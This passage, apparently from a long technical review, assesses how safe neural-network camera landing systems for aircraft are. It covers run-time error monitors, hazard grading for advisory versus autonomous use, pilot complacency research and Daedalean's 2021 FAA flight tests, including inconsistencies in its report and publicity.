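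The second incident happened in cruise between airports, when the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges that resembled the ends of a runway. The position check is enough to reject this detection, because the database has no runway there. The out-of-distribution score should also flag it, since Daedalean tested the score on crops of this kind. The position check is weaker close to an airport, where a straight canal beside a real runway could match the database entry. Catching the error would then depend on the score and the pilot.

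In the third case, the database contained a slightly wrong runway width, so the system underestimated distance and height. Nothing was wrong with the image, so no image check could have caught the error. The main protection is quality control of the database before flight.

In flight, satellite navigation could again reveal the error. If the width entry is 5% too small, the distance error at 2,000 metres is ten times the GPS uncertainty that Daedalean assumed. The corner-consistency test of Valentin and colleagues could also detect the error in principle, because a wrong width with a correct length changes the runway's shape. But at long range a 5% width error can amount to a single pixel, which is about the typical uncertainty of their network.

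### Inside the limits but unlike the training data

The limits in the table allow conditions that Daedalean's data covered poorly. A 60-metre-wide runway in a desert on a clear afternoon can satisfy every limit, but the data had a gap for runways wider than 50 metres, and Balduzzi and colleagues said they still needed images of desert surroundings. The limits also allow all seasons and any weather with enough visibility, but the data was thin for poor weather.

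Such gaps are hard to avoid because the limits use about a dozen numbers to describe a scene, while the crop that the network receives contains 49,152 (128 × 128 pixels in three colours). No limit specifies the colour of the soil, the pattern of repairs in the tarmac or the shadow of a cloud across the threshold.

The limits also apply to each quantity separately. A glide angle of 7° and a lateral deviation of 4° are both within them, but Daedalean had few images that combined a steep approach with a large offset. When its engineers divided the ranges of the position parameters into 1,000 cells, about 300 contained no images.

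Simple upper and lower limits may not match the conditions in which a system works. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (2025) describes an algorithm that searches for conditions in which a vision-based landing system remains stable. In tests with simulated and Google Earth images, the sets of conditions it found were non-convex, which means that a system can work in two combinations of conditions and fail in one that lies between them.

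Training data can include images outside a system's operating limits. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared a public set of 12,212 synthetic training images with limits for a runway detector. Only 64% of the images fell within the limits on position and orientation, and the researchers discarded the rest. If they had kept those images, a check for resemblance to the training data would have accepted images outside the limits.

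A network can fail even on an image that is inside the operating limits and similar to its training data. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend separate monitors for the operating limits, for unusual images and for unusual behaviour inside the network.

### How well the monitors perform

The false alarm rate of the corner-consistency test depends on how accurate the predicted uncertainties are. The corners give eight coordinates for six unknowns, so they can disagree in two independent ways. If the predicted uncertainties are right, the chance that the test statistic for a fault-free image exceeds a threshold T is e^(−T/2). A false alarm rate of one in 1,000 therefore requires a threshold of 13.8. If the real errors are 20% larger than predicted, which is roughly what Valentin and colleagues found, the rate rises to about eight in 1,000. Predicted uncertainties that are too large reduce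 false alarms but let more faults through.

On the validation images, the measured mismatches closely followed the theoretical curve. But every fault in the experiment was an artificial copy of the 184-metre error, so the results do not show how the test would perform on smaller errors or on the mistakes networks make during real approaches.

Dario and colleagues tested their three monitors on a runway detector's actual mistakes. They trained a small detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. The first monitor compared the aircraft's position and orientation with the operating limits. The second measured brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the number of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. The third recorded the range of values in the network's last layer for correct detections and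 rejected any detection whose values fell outside it.

The detector made an error on about 20% of the images. The table shows the results as percentages of all images.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Operating limits | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Unusual images | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Network behaviour | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
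| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors. But they rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting the same number at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The detector was wrong on 18% of the images that the monitors accepted, compared with 20% of all images. Only the behaviour monitor did much better than chance on its own, catching 20% of the errors while rejecting 11% of the images.

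The results changed when the researchers damaged the images artificially. With medium blur, the detector failed on 42% of the images, and the image monitor rejected every one of them. In the thickest artificial fog, the detector was still right on 71% of the images, but the monitor rejected nearly all of those too. With medium "frosted" blur, which resembles a view through frosted glass, the detector failed on 39% of the images, and the monitor caught only 6 of those 39 percentage points. The monitor relies on four simple image properties, so it can detect only damage that changes them.

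Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems. Their test was severe in some respects, because the detector was small, a box counted as correct only if it overlapped closely with the real runway, and each image was treated separately. The three monitors together rejected 39% of the detector's correct results, but a landing system's filter can bridge a few rejected frames, so the system would not necessarily lose guidance for 39% of the approach. The errors that the monitors missed are harder to discount, because neighbouring frames tend to share the same mistake.

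To measure such errors in metres, engineers need better ground truth than the GPS position from Daedalean's flights. *PASS* (2026) describes a simulator for developing monitors for landings in very low visibility. The simulator provides the exact camera pose for each image and the true position of the runway's corners and lines. Users choose the monitor and can count how often it accepts a dangerously wrong position, but only for the runways and weather that the simulator can reproduce.

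## How the advisory role and the watching pilot limit harm

Run-time checks stop only some of a network's mistakes, and the rest reach the pilot or autopilot using its output. A pilot can ignore a wrong glide path indication, but an autopilot follows it. Balduzzi and colleagues compared the two cases in a functional hazard analysis of Daedalean's landing system, which grades the failure conditions of each function.

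### One system graded in two roles

Balduzzi and colleagues split the system into three functions: detecting a runway, providing landing guidance and monitoring the system itself. They graded failures of these functions in the advisory role and in an autonomous role, where the guidance goes to an autopilot and no human is part of the system. The autonomous role was outside the project's scope, so they included it only as an example.

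| Failure | Advisory role | Autonomous role |
|---|---|---|
| Runway detection lost, with or without warning | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance lost, with warning | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance lost, no warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| Guidance wrong, with warning | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance wrong, no warning | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitoring lost | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitoring raises false alarms | Minor | Minor |

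Most failures are graded Minor whether the system advises a pilot or guides an autopilot, because the pilot lands by looking out of the window or a higher-level system switches to another way of landing. The grades differ when a failure comes without warning. If the guidance disappears silently, a pilot notices when trying to use it, but an autopilot stops descending and holds its attitude or altitude until the higher-level system detects the problem. If the guidance is wrong instead of missing, the autopilot may fly a working aircraft into the ground.

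The worst grade for each function should set its design assurance level:

| Function | Advisory role | Autonomous role |
|---|---|---|
| Runway detection | D | D |
| Landing guidance | C | A |
| Monitoring | C | A |

These levels match the FAA's scale for airliners. Its scale for light single-engine aircraft, such as the Cessna 182 in Daedalean's Florida tests, would require only level C for guidance and monitoring in both roles. The roles would differ only in the permitted failure rate.

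Level D looks too low for runway detection. Balduzzi and colleagues list locking onto the wrong runway, or onto something that is not a runway, among the causes of undetected wrong guidance. A detector error can therefore contribute to a Major failure in the advisory role and, by the same logic, to a Catastrophic one in the autonomous role. Level D is enough only if something reliably catches the false lock. In the advisory role, the pilot catches it by comparing a thumbnail of the detected object with the real runway. The list for the autonomous role has no entry for false detections, and the runway database cannot rule out a neighbouring runway.

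### What the pilot has to do

Undetected wrong guidance is only Major in the advisory role because Balduzzi and colleagues expect the crew to detect it visually, correct the approach and land another way. That expectation has four premises:

- The pilot can see the runway.
- The pilot is looking at it, and not just at the display.
- The pilot notices that the guidance is wrong.
- There is enough time and height left to correct the path.

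If any of them is false, the pilot is doing the autopilot's job and the outcome could be the same. Even if all four are true, the grade is debatable. The analysis grades this failure Major because of a "large reduction of safety margins", but uses nearly the same words to justify a Hazardous grade in the autonomous role.

The FAA's targets give a rough idea of how reliable the pilot has to be. Suppose wrong guidance occurs as often as the Major target for a light single allows, once in 10,000 flight hours, and every error the pilot misses causes a fatal crash. Pilots could then miss at most one error in 100 and still meet the Catastrophic target of one in a million hours. With the airliner targets, they could miss only one in 10,000. Many missed errors would be harmless, so the real requirement is looser. But Balduzzi and colleagues leave methods of verification out of their tables, so the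 expectation about the crew remains an assumption.

All ten entries in the advisory list include a note that the crew is using the system in daytime visual conditions, as the flight manual requires. The good-weather limit is therefore part of the safety argument, as well as a limit on what the camera can handle. In cloud, the pilot would have no visual approach to fall back on, so wrong advice could be as dangerous as a wrong autopilot command.

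The pilot whom this limit protects is also responsible for enforcing it. A pilot who is keen to land may keep following the display as haze thickens, since it continues to show guidance for as long as the network detects a runway.

Pilots can easily notice some errors, such as a runway outline drawn around a river. A path that is slightly too shallow is much harder to notice. If the display leads the pilot down a 2° path instead of a 3° one, the aircraft is 35 metres up instead of 52 at one kilometre from the threshold. The runway is still straight ahead and looks only a little flatter than usual.

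Many airports have a PAPI, a row of lights beside the runway whose colours show whether an aircraft is too high or too low. Daedalean's concept of operations does not assume that the runway has a PAPI or an instrument landing system (ILS), so the pilot may have no precise reference to check the system against.

Balduzzi and colleagues expect the crew to notice "erratic behaviour", but guidance can be wrong without being erratic. For example, a wrong runway width in the database produces a steady error. The Kalman filter also smooths jumps between frames, which makes the display easier to follow but removes one sign that the network is performing poorly.

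### How well people monitor automation

Human-factors research examines whether the pilot is looking and notices in time. CASA (2021), the Australian aviation regulator, says in a guide for pilots that humans are "notoriously unreliable at monitoring systems". A research review, *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, describes two reasons. People cannot sustain attention efficiently for hours while waiting for rare events. They also become complacent, relying uncritically on a system that rarely fails and believing it to be more capable than it is.

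The limits of sustained attention matter less for a landing display. At 70 knots, Daedalean's system gives guidance for only about 87 seconds per approach. Complacency matters more, because it builds up over many flights and grows as the network improves. The chance of harm is roughly

P(harm) = P(guidance wrong without warning) × P(pilot misses it, given that it is wrong)

and the two factors are linked. Suppose the guidance is wrong on one approach in 100 and the pilot misses one error in 50, so that one approach in 5,000 is dangerous. A better network then makes errors 100 times rarer, but the pilot has come to trust it and now misses one in five. One approach in 50,000 is dangerous, which is a tenfold improvement instead of a hundredfold one.

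Distraction has a similar effect. A survey of 276 pilots at a US airline, published in AeroSafety World (2010), covers "distraction complacency", in which pilots fail to notice the autopilot's state after reprogramming the flight computer or being interrupted. A pilot landing alone is interrupted on most approaches by the radio, other traffic and the landing checklist.

**Response times.** Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, measured how pilots of small aircraft respond to autopilot malfunctions. They ran two studies for the FAA, with 29 and 24 instrument-rated pilots, in a simulator set up as a single-engine Piper Malibu. They told the pilots that the research was about the routine use of autopilots. Each pilot then met four malfunctions during a flight of a little over an hour. Certification practice at the time assumed that a pilot starts to recover within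 three seconds of recognising a failure, or within one second on an approach, when pilots are supposedly more attentive.

| Malfunction | Response measured | Median | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll motor runs to its stop (12–15° per second) | First response | 3.1 s | 4.9 s |
| Autopilot rolls past the chosen bank angle (6° per second) | Autopilot disconnected | 8.5 s | 107 s |
| Nose drifts down (0.2° per second) | First response | 12.5 s | 74 s |
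| Attitude indicator drifts and the autopilot follows it | First diagnosis | 34.8 s | 263 s |

The measures differ from row to row, but pilots took longer to catch the slower malfunctions. Landing guidance that goes wrong smoothly is more like the nose drift than the violent roll. In 12.5 seconds, an aircraft flying at 70 knots on a 3° path covers 450 metres and descends 24 metres. The slowest response to the nose drift would have taken up most of Daedalean's 87 seconds.

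The first study also cast doubt on the assumption that pilots are more attentive on approach. Some pilots had a trim failure during an approach and others during a climb. Beringer and Harris found no significant difference in average response time between the two groups, and suggested that certifiers consider no longer treating approaches separately.

One malfunction in the second study was much more dangerous. The trim motor, which relieves the pilot of steady control forces, pushed the nose down while another part of the autopilot at first hid the effect. Thirteen of the 24 pilots did not recover before the aircraft went too fast or came within 100 feet of the ground in a steep descent. A warning tone made no apparent difference, since seven of the 13 had the tone and six did not.

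These results do not transfer directly to an advisory display. The pilots were flying between cloud layers and could not see the ground, and the autopilot was moving the aircraft. A pilot using Daedalean's display flies by hand, with a runway in view and its supposed outline on the screen. The remedy is also simpler, because a pilot who distrusts the display can stop following it, whereas stopping the runaway trim meant pulling the right circuit breaker. However, pilots who have already met one malfunction in a simulator are likely to expect another, while an owner flying a hundredth uneventful approach is unlikely to expect one.

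**Time to correct.** The operating limits help here. On the 2° path in the earlier example, the aircraft is 28 seconds from the threshold at one kilometre out. A pilot who takes 12.5 seconds to notice the error still has about 15 seconds to level off, which is enough. The guidance also stops 0.3 nautical miles from the threshold, so the pilot has to look outside for the last 15 seconds. A pilot with a typical response time can correct the error, but the slowest pilots in the table cannot do so in time.

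### A Major grade that depended on the pilot

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a grade depends on an untested assumption about pilots. Its two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved MCAS, which was conventional software rather than a neural network, and which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined how Boeing had assessed the danger of MCAS activating by mistake.

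Boeing graded this failure Major in normal flight. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, counteract it immediately and follow the procedure for runaway trim. Its engineers tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the trim as MCAS would. They did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement, so the test pilots did not face the shaking control column and disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings that crews had on the two accident flights. Neither of those crews responded as Boeing had assumed. On an earlier flight of one of the two aircraft, with the same sensor fault, the crew eventually switched off the electric trim and landed safely.

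A wrong advisory display would probably do much less harm than MCAS did, because it cannot move a control surface. But tests of Daedalean's system would repeat the MCAS testing mistake if they checked whether pilots notice a wrong outline only on an otherwise quiet approach. If satellite navigation had just failed, the pilot would be relying on the camera more than usual while also dealing with other alerts and the loss of the map.

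The NTSB called for more robust ways to validate assumptions about how pilots respond to failures. HeraldNet's report on the recommendations included a suggestion that tests use regular airline pilots as well as highly experienced test pilots.

### Test pilots and owner-pilots

The choice of pilot matters even more for light aircraft. In Florida, Daedalean asked the FAA observers on board to check whether the outline matched the runway, how far away the system found the runway, and whether the picture jittered or the system lost the runway. The observers knew that the system was a prototype and that the flight was meant to find its faults. An owner-pilot has to fly the aircraft and check the system alone, and has bought the equipment expecting it to work.

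Training may not close the gap. When Beringer and Harris did their research, no regulation required pilots to train on an autopilot before using one. Half of the pilots in their second study were instructors and half held the highest grade of licence, yet their last autopilot training was typically three years old, and 64% had not flown with an autopilot for more than six months. Some evidence suggests that practice helps. In the first study, pilots who had experienced an autopilot failure more recently tended to respond faster to three of the four malfunctions. Airline pilots get regular practice, and *Trust but Verify* (Bhana, 2010) reports that experienced ones have developed strategies against complacency. An owner who flies alone a few times a month has less opportunity to develop them.

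Flight tests with a briefed crew can therefore show that the testing was safe, but they provide little evidence that the advisory role will protect ordinary users. A more relevant experiment would put owner-pilots in a simulator, give them a long series of accurate approaches, and then introduce a small, steady error without warning. The proportion who followed the error would estimate the second factor in the formula for harm.

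In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) states that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the human needs a workable role, with training, alerts, and the means to override the system and recover. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. It also wants the amount of evidence to match the degree of reliance on the system. By that standard, calling a display advisory does little to reduce the evidence needed if pilots come to depend on it.

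### Advice is safest when the pilot needs it least

On a clear day at a familiar airport, a pilot can easily check the display and could land just as well without it. In conditions where the display would be more useful, such as haze or an unfamiliar strip with no PAPI, the pilot would have less to check it against, so the advisory role would give less protection against its errors.

Daedalean's engineers have two replies. One is that pilots often have accidents when they can see clearly. Balduzzi and colleagues cite the accident figures for landings and clear weather, as well as an EASA report that rates perception as the highest human risk factor. Seeing a runway is easier than judging whether the aircraft is on a 3° approach to it, so a display could prevent accidents even in good weather.

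The argument is sound, but it weakens the premise that the pilot will notice an error. If pilots misjudge visual approaches often enough to need help, their visual judgement is a poor check on that help. Pilots can both need the network and catch its errors only if the two seldom make the same mistake on the same approach. Suppose a pilot misjudges one approach in 20 and the network one in 1,000. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on one approach in 20,000. But a pilot who looks at the display before the runway does not judge independently, and may see what the display has led them to expect.

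The camera can also act as a backup when satellite navigation fails, and testing this was one of the project's goals. The benefit is modest within the present operating limits, because a pilot who can see the runway can land without satellite guidance. A backup would be much more useful in poor weather, which the camera cannot handle, or on an aircraft without a pilot, where wrong guidance is classed as Catastrophic.

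### From advice to autonomy

EASA classifies AI systems by the role they leave to the human. The descriptions below follow its 2026 conference paper, and the landing examples illustrate how a runway camera would fit into this classification.

| Level | Relation between system and human | Example for landing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | The network runs and a recorder stores its output |
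| 1 | Supports a person's perception, analysis or decisions | The display shows deviations and the pilot flies |
| 2 | Acts automatically under human oversight | The camera steers through the autopilot and the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | The aircraft lands itself without a supervising pilot |

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* uses Daedalean's landing system as a worked example. EASA's earlier guidance classified the system as Level 1. Balduzzi and colleagues put the autonomous role at Levels 2 to 3.

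The levels describe how the pilot and the system divide the work, but the danger does not rise evenly from one level to the next. The research on complacency applies most strongly at Level 2, where the pilot has nothing to do on a normal approach except wait for an error. At Level 1 the pilot is flying and has to look outside. A closed-loop test flight puts the safety pilot in the same position as a Level 2 pilot, though a briefed safety pilot expects trouble and has a hand near the controls.

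At Level 3, equipment has to take over the pilot's checking. For both Catastrophic entries, undetected wrong guidance and loss of monitoring, Balduzzi and colleagues say the aircraft needs an independent function that cross-checks the guidance against other sensors. If the camera guidance were wrong once in 10,000 flight hours, the cross-check could miss at most one error in 100 to meet the Catastrophic target for a light single-engine aircraft, and at most one in 100,000 to meet the target for an airliner.

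This calculation is valid only if the check does not fail for the same reasons as the camera. The corner-consistency test of Valentin and colleagues does not meet this condition, because it examines the output of the same network on the same image. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) analyses the internal computations of a corner-finding network. That may reveal flaws in how the network finds corners, but glare or a dirty lens would still affect both the network and the analysis.

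Other sensors are a better source of independence. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) outlines an autonomous aircraft that gets landing guidance from a camera, the ILS and GPS. Separate low-level flight controls can prevent a stall or an extreme bank whatever the guidance commands, but they might not detect a stable descent towards the wrong place as a fault.

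GPS is the obvious cross-check at an airfield without an ILS, but it has weaknesses. The 10-metre uncertainty that Daedalean assumed is small enough to reveal that the vision system has locked onto a distant parallel runway, but it is about a third of the aircraft's height when the guidance stops. The comparison also needs the runway's coordinates, which come from the same database as its width, so a badly wrong entry could corrupt both the camera's estimate and the GPS check. If GPS fails, the aircraft loses the cross-check just when the camera is supposed to be the backup.

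When two sources disagree, comparing them doesn't show which is wrong, so the aircraft can only abandon the approach unless a third source identifies the error. Balduzzi and colleagues grade a detected failure as Minor in the autonomous role on the assumption that "an alternate landing method exists". There may be no such method at a small airfield with no ILS, during a GPS outage and with nobody on board to look out of the window.

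## The 2021 landing tests in Florida and Daedalean's later flights

Daedalean demonstrated its landing system to the FAA on 31 March 2021 at three airports on Florida's Atlantic coast, and two of the failures in the company's hazard analysis occurred during the flights. Guidance disappeared for a few seconds on some approaches and was wrong on others. Balduzzi and colleagues class both as failures without warning because Daedalean had not finished the monitoring that should detect them. Neither endangered the aircraft, because the system could only display guidance and the pilot could see the runway.

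The FAA sponsored and published the report on these flights, but the findings are the authors' own and not FAA policy, according to a notice at the front. Daedalean's staff wrote the report, so the company was evaluating its own prototype.

### The aircraft, the crew and the runways

A pilot from Avidyne flew an experimental Cessna 182 with a camera under its right wing. Daedalean invited two FAA staff aboard to watch a tablet that showed the runway outline, the aircraft's position and its deviations from the glide path. People on the ground saw the same picture over a mobile phone link, and the guidance also appeared on Avidyne's cockpit display. Daedalean asked the observers to compare the tablet with the cockpit display and to note any human-factors concerns. The chapter on the flights includes only one of their observations, which was about the evening.

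A recorder stored GPS positions as the reference for scoring the guidance. The system itself used GPS only to help select the runway before each approach. This matters for using the camera as a backup for GPS, because the flights tested whether the camera could guide an aircraft to a runway that GPS had helped to pick.

The prototype differed from the system in the rest of the report in four ways:

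- The team had switched off out-of-distribution detection.
- The graphics processor was slower than the planned one, so the runway detector ran only once every 1.4 seconds.
- The filter contained extra monitoring logic that the report does not describe.
- Guidance continued to touchdown, although the operating limits end at 0.3 NM. Balduzzi and colleagues do not evaluate this last part.

Before the tests, Daedalean had made three two-hour flights in the area to collect training data. They produced more than 40 approaches and about 20,000 images, roughly a tenth of the real images in the project. Twenty-five of the approaches were to runway 10 at Sebastian, where the test flights began. The training data contained nothing from Vero Beach, so its two runways were used to test the system at an unfamiliar airport. The two runways share the same terrain and surroundings, however.

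The first flight took off at 12:37 in clear weather with scattered clouds and lasted an hour and a half. The second took off at 18:06 and lasted an hour and three quarters, continuing past sunset. The results below come from the report's main text.

| Flight | Runway | Training approaches | Test approaches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midday | Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4 | Guidance on all four, briefly lost on two |
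| Midday | Vero Beach 12L | 0 | 4 | Guidance on two, none on two |
| Midday | Melbourne 9L | 4 | 1 | Guidance on an 8° descent |
| Evening | Vero Beach 12R | 0 | 3 | Guidance on all three, with distance and height slightly too small on the first |
| Evening | Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7 | Guidance on all seven, starting at 1.4 NM and later closer in |
| Evening | Melbourne 9L | 4 | 1 | No runway detected |

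### How accurate the guidance was

On the first approach, a 4° descent to Sebastian, guidance began about 1.9 NM from the runway and stayed within 0.3° of the GPS track most of the way. Daedalean measures vertical deviation as an angle from a point on the extended glide path one kilometre beyond the threshold, so an error of 0.3° is about 24 metres of height at 1.9 NM and about 8 metres at 0.3 NM.

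GPS was too coarse to confirm the second figure, because its assumed uncertainty of 10 metres amounts to 0.37° at 0.3 NM, which is wider than the band. The engineers later corrected the GPS heights using the altitude at touchdown, but this removes only a constant offset, not an error that changed during the descent. Over roughly the last half nautical mile, the comparison can rule out gross errors in the guidance but can't show that it was accurate to 0.3°.

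On the evening flight's first approach to Vero Beach, the database had the wrong runway width, which made the distance and height estimates too small. The glide angle stayed within the same 0.3° band, as expected from the geometry. Balduzzi and colleagues do not give the size of the width error.

The report doesn't give an average or worst error for either flight. It includes a plot for every approach, and Daedalean put videos of them online. For most approaches, the only written assessment is that the system performed well.

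### Losing the runway in hard turns

On approaches 2 and 4 of the midday flight, the pilot deliberately swerved off course with fast turns. The system lost the runway both times and found it again after a few seconds, the time the slow computer took to make two or three detections.

Between detections, the software used the rotation of the image to estimate where the runway had moved in the picture. A rough calculation shows why 1.4 seconds was too long. At 70 knots and 30° of bank, an aircraft turns about 9° per second, or 13° between detections. From one nautical mile away, the runway at Sebastian fits in a box a little over 1° across. The crop sent to the second network is three times as wide, which leaves a little over 1° of margin on each side. An error of about 10% in the estimated rotation is enough to push part of the runway out of the crop.

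Balduzzi and colleagues expect faster hardware to make such losses highly unlikely, and a simple calculation supports this. If the detector processed all six frames each second, the aircraft would turn only 1.5° between detections, and the same proportional error would shift the crop by 0.15°.

They also calculate how often a tracker would lose a runway because the network missed it. If the network misses the runway in one frame in ten and the tracker gives up after five misses in a row, the chance of losing the runway during five minutes of tracking is about 1.6%. If the tracker waits for ten misses, the chance falls to about one in six million. This calculation assumes that misses are independent, but glare or haze can hide a runway for many consecutive frames. In that case, waiting for ten misses instead of five delays the loss by less than a second.

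### Tracks on the wrong object

The system's other failures on the midday flight were mixing up parallel runways at Vero Beach and, in cruise, briefly tracking a river with two bridges. According to the main text, the mix-up happened on approaches 6 and 8, where the uncertainty was very high and the system withheld guidance.

The tracker guards well against random mistakes but not against objects like this river. For stray detections to form a false track, they have to occur in several consecutive frames and line up. If p is the chance of a false detection in a frame, A is the fraction of the picture in which it has to fall, and n is the number of detections needed, the probability is at most

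(A × p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1, A = 0.01 and n = 5, the formula gives 10⁻¹⁵. It doesn't apply to a river with bridges, which is in the same place in every frame and which the network can mistake for a runway every time. Balduzzi and colleagues attribute the false detections in Florida mostly to a lack of training data and to deliberately chosen settings that made the detector less likely to miss a runway but more likely to accept something else as one.

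The appendix describes a worse outcome on approaches 6 and 8 of what it labels the second flight, when the system tracked something outside the runway and displayed wrong guidance. The main text does not mention these tracking failures, and the safety assessment attributes the second flight's wrong guidance only to the runway width.

The report's summary gives a total of eighteen approaches, and the main text lists eight on the first flight and ten on the second. The total almost certainly leaves out the landing at Melbourne that ended each flight, since adding those two landings makes twenty, the number of plots in the appendix. With them included, the main text has nine approaches on the first flight and eleven on the second, while the appendix has eleven on the first and nine on the second.

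The appendix probably swaps the two flights, because its account of the second flight closely matches the main text's account of the first. Both describe nine approaches, with the runway lost in hard turns on approaches 2 and 4. On approaches 6 and 8, the appendix reports tracks outside the runway, and the main text reports trouble with the parallel runway.

A simple swap does not explain everything, however. The appendix's runway labels fit neither order. On approach 9 of the appendix's first flight, several runways were in view and the system gave no guidance, which sounds like the main text's account of Vero Beach. The wrong width affects approaches 8 and 10 of that flight, not the first approach of the evening.

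If the flights are swapped, the two accounts contradict each other about the same two approaches, and the main text's example of a system detecting its own uncertainty would be a case of wrong guidance on the pilot's display. If they are not swapped, the main text omits two serious failures. Either way, the prototype displayed wrong guidance on two of twenty approaches for a reason unrelated to the database.

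Out-of-distribution detection should catch this kind of error. In the appendix, Balduzzi and colleagues report that the later version of the system easily detects the situation and gives no guidance. In their test on false detections, at the threshold they chose, the check accepted 96.4% of the crops that showed a runway, and 98.6% of the crops it accepted showed one. But they chose the threshold for its results on this same material, so the figures are probably somewhat better than the check would achieve on new flights. The runways it wrongly rejected were hard to see, very distant or very close, which suggests that it would have withheld some useful guidance on the evening flight.

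### Glare and dusk

The evening flight is the best evidence on poor light, although the main text's account of glare is confusing. It describes severe glare on the first few approaches, but the first three were to runway 12R at Vero Beach. Runways are numbered by compass direction in tens of degrees, so 12R points southeast, away from the evening sun. The published picture of glare comes from approach 4, at Sebastian, where runway 23 points southwest. The good results at Vero Beach therefore don't show that the system can handle glare on an unfamiliar runway.

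At Sebastian, guidance initially began at about 1.4 NM. The distance shrank as the light faded but stayed above 1 NM on all seven approaches. The midday figure of 1.9 NM came from a runway with 25 approaches in the training data, compared with two for Sebastian's, so the difference may not be due to light alone. The decline over the seven evening approaches is better evidence of the effect of light, since they all used the same runway. Starting at 1 NM leaves about 36 seconds of guidance at 70 knots, compared with 87 seconds from the 2 NM limit.

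The detector found no runway on the last landing, at Melbourne. Darkness is a more likely cause than unfamiliarity, because the runway is 46 metres wide, the widest in the test, and Daedalean had trained on four approaches to it. The FAA pilots reported that the system failed to detect a runway in the evening even though they could see it. Balduzzi and colleagues do not say which approach this was. The description fits the Melbourne landing, but if the pilots meant Sebastian, it conflicts with the claim that guidance began more than 1 NM out every time.

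The pilots could see more than the network because the camera's fixed aperture and short exposure made its picture much darker. By then the flight was also outside the operating limit for the sun's height. The pilot landed visually.

### How Daedalean publicised the results

Four months after the flights, Daedalean released a video of eight of the landings. The video's text, which appears in Future Transport News' *Land Safely! Daedalean’s Visual Landing System* (2021), describes sharp rolls intended to make the Visual Landing System (VLS) lose the runway and concludes, "VLS won." The technical report, however, records that the system lost the runway on both midday approaches with hard turns.

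According to the video text, the system also detected an unseen runway from almost 3 NM. Both this and the report's 1.9 NM can be true, because the detector can draw a box around a runway before the system is ready to give guidance. A pilot would care more about the distance at which guidance is ready. When the FAA put the report online in May 2022, Daedalean's announcement, reprinted in Future Transport News' *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*, repeated the 3 NM figure and mentioned none of the failures.

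### The helicopter flights with Moog

In the Florida tests, a wrong output from the vision system could not move the aircraft. Moog (2024), an American maker of flight controls and avionics, later announced that its subsidiary Genesys Aerosystems had successfully tested Daedalean's evaluation kit on a Bell OH-58 Kiowa helicopter. The two companies then agreed to plan how to build the technology into Genesys cockpit equipment. The announcement contains no measurements.

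Other manufacturers were trying Daedalean's equipment. AIN's *Daedalean* page lists tests in an Eclipse 550 twinjet, and Future Transport News' *A Deep Dive into Leonardo’s Tests of Daedalean’s OmniX* describes the helicopter maker's tests of the traffic detection. But only in the Moog flights is Daedalean's output known to have steered an aircraft.

The closed-loop tests became public in 2025. Daedalean's software worked out the helicopter's position by recognising features on the ground and sent that position to a Genesys flight management system, which follows the planned route and was linked to the autopilot. In an interview with Vertical, Daedalean's Bas Gouverneur described a 70-nautical-mile circuit that imitated a low-altitude search pattern. The helicopter flew it without any satellite signal and finished with optical landing guidance.

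This is a harder test than the Florida flights in one respect, because the crew has no satellite position to compare with the software's estimate. If the software places the helicopter 50 metres north of its true position, the autopilot flies 50 metres south of the route while the navigation display shows the helicopter on course. The crew can notice the error only by looking outside or using another instrument. At low altitude, an error of 50 metres could cause the helicopter to hit a mast.

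Completing a circuit of this length suggests that the position estimate never drifted far enough to end the flight, but it does not show how large the errors were. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* is the most detailed account of the tests, but it does not include position errors, the number of flights, what the pilots did or how often they took over. The errors could have been measured against a log from a satellite receiver that was disconnected from the autopilot, but AIN does not mention whether Moog and Daedalean kept one.

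AIN describes a system that finds a landing site, sends it to the flight management system as a new waypoint and generates a path to it. The tests also made landing easier by marking each site with an AprilTag, a printed square pattern, similar to a QR code, that software can recognise reliably. Because the tag's size is known, the system can calculate the distance to it from a single camera's images, as Daedalean's aeroplane system does with the width of a runway. Programs usually find such tags with conventional code, so landing beside one need not involve a neural network. Recognising an unmarked clearing as a safe place to land is a different problem, which AIN describes as a task for future versions.

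AIN also describes the camera landings as far more accurate than GPS approaches, whose horizontal errors can exceed 5 metres. This is plausible when the camera is close to a tag of known size, but the article gives no measured touchdown error.

Avionews' *UAS. Destinus acquires Daedalean to enhance its flight systems with AI* reported that Destinus, a Dutch developer of autonomous aircraft for civilian and defence customers, had a binding agreement to buy Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. The purchase was expected to be completed by the end of 2025.

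## Flights in which vision steered the aircraft: ATTOL and later Airbus projects

Airbus used a camera-based system to land an airliner in 2020, five years before the helicopter tests by Moog and Daedalean became public. The landings were the last stage of ATTOL, short for Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing. A wrong estimate from the system could change the path of the A350, whereas on Daedalean's Florida flights it could only mislead a pilot. Yet the announcements about ATTOL contain far less about the system's errors than Daedalean's report does.

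### From video recording to automatic landing

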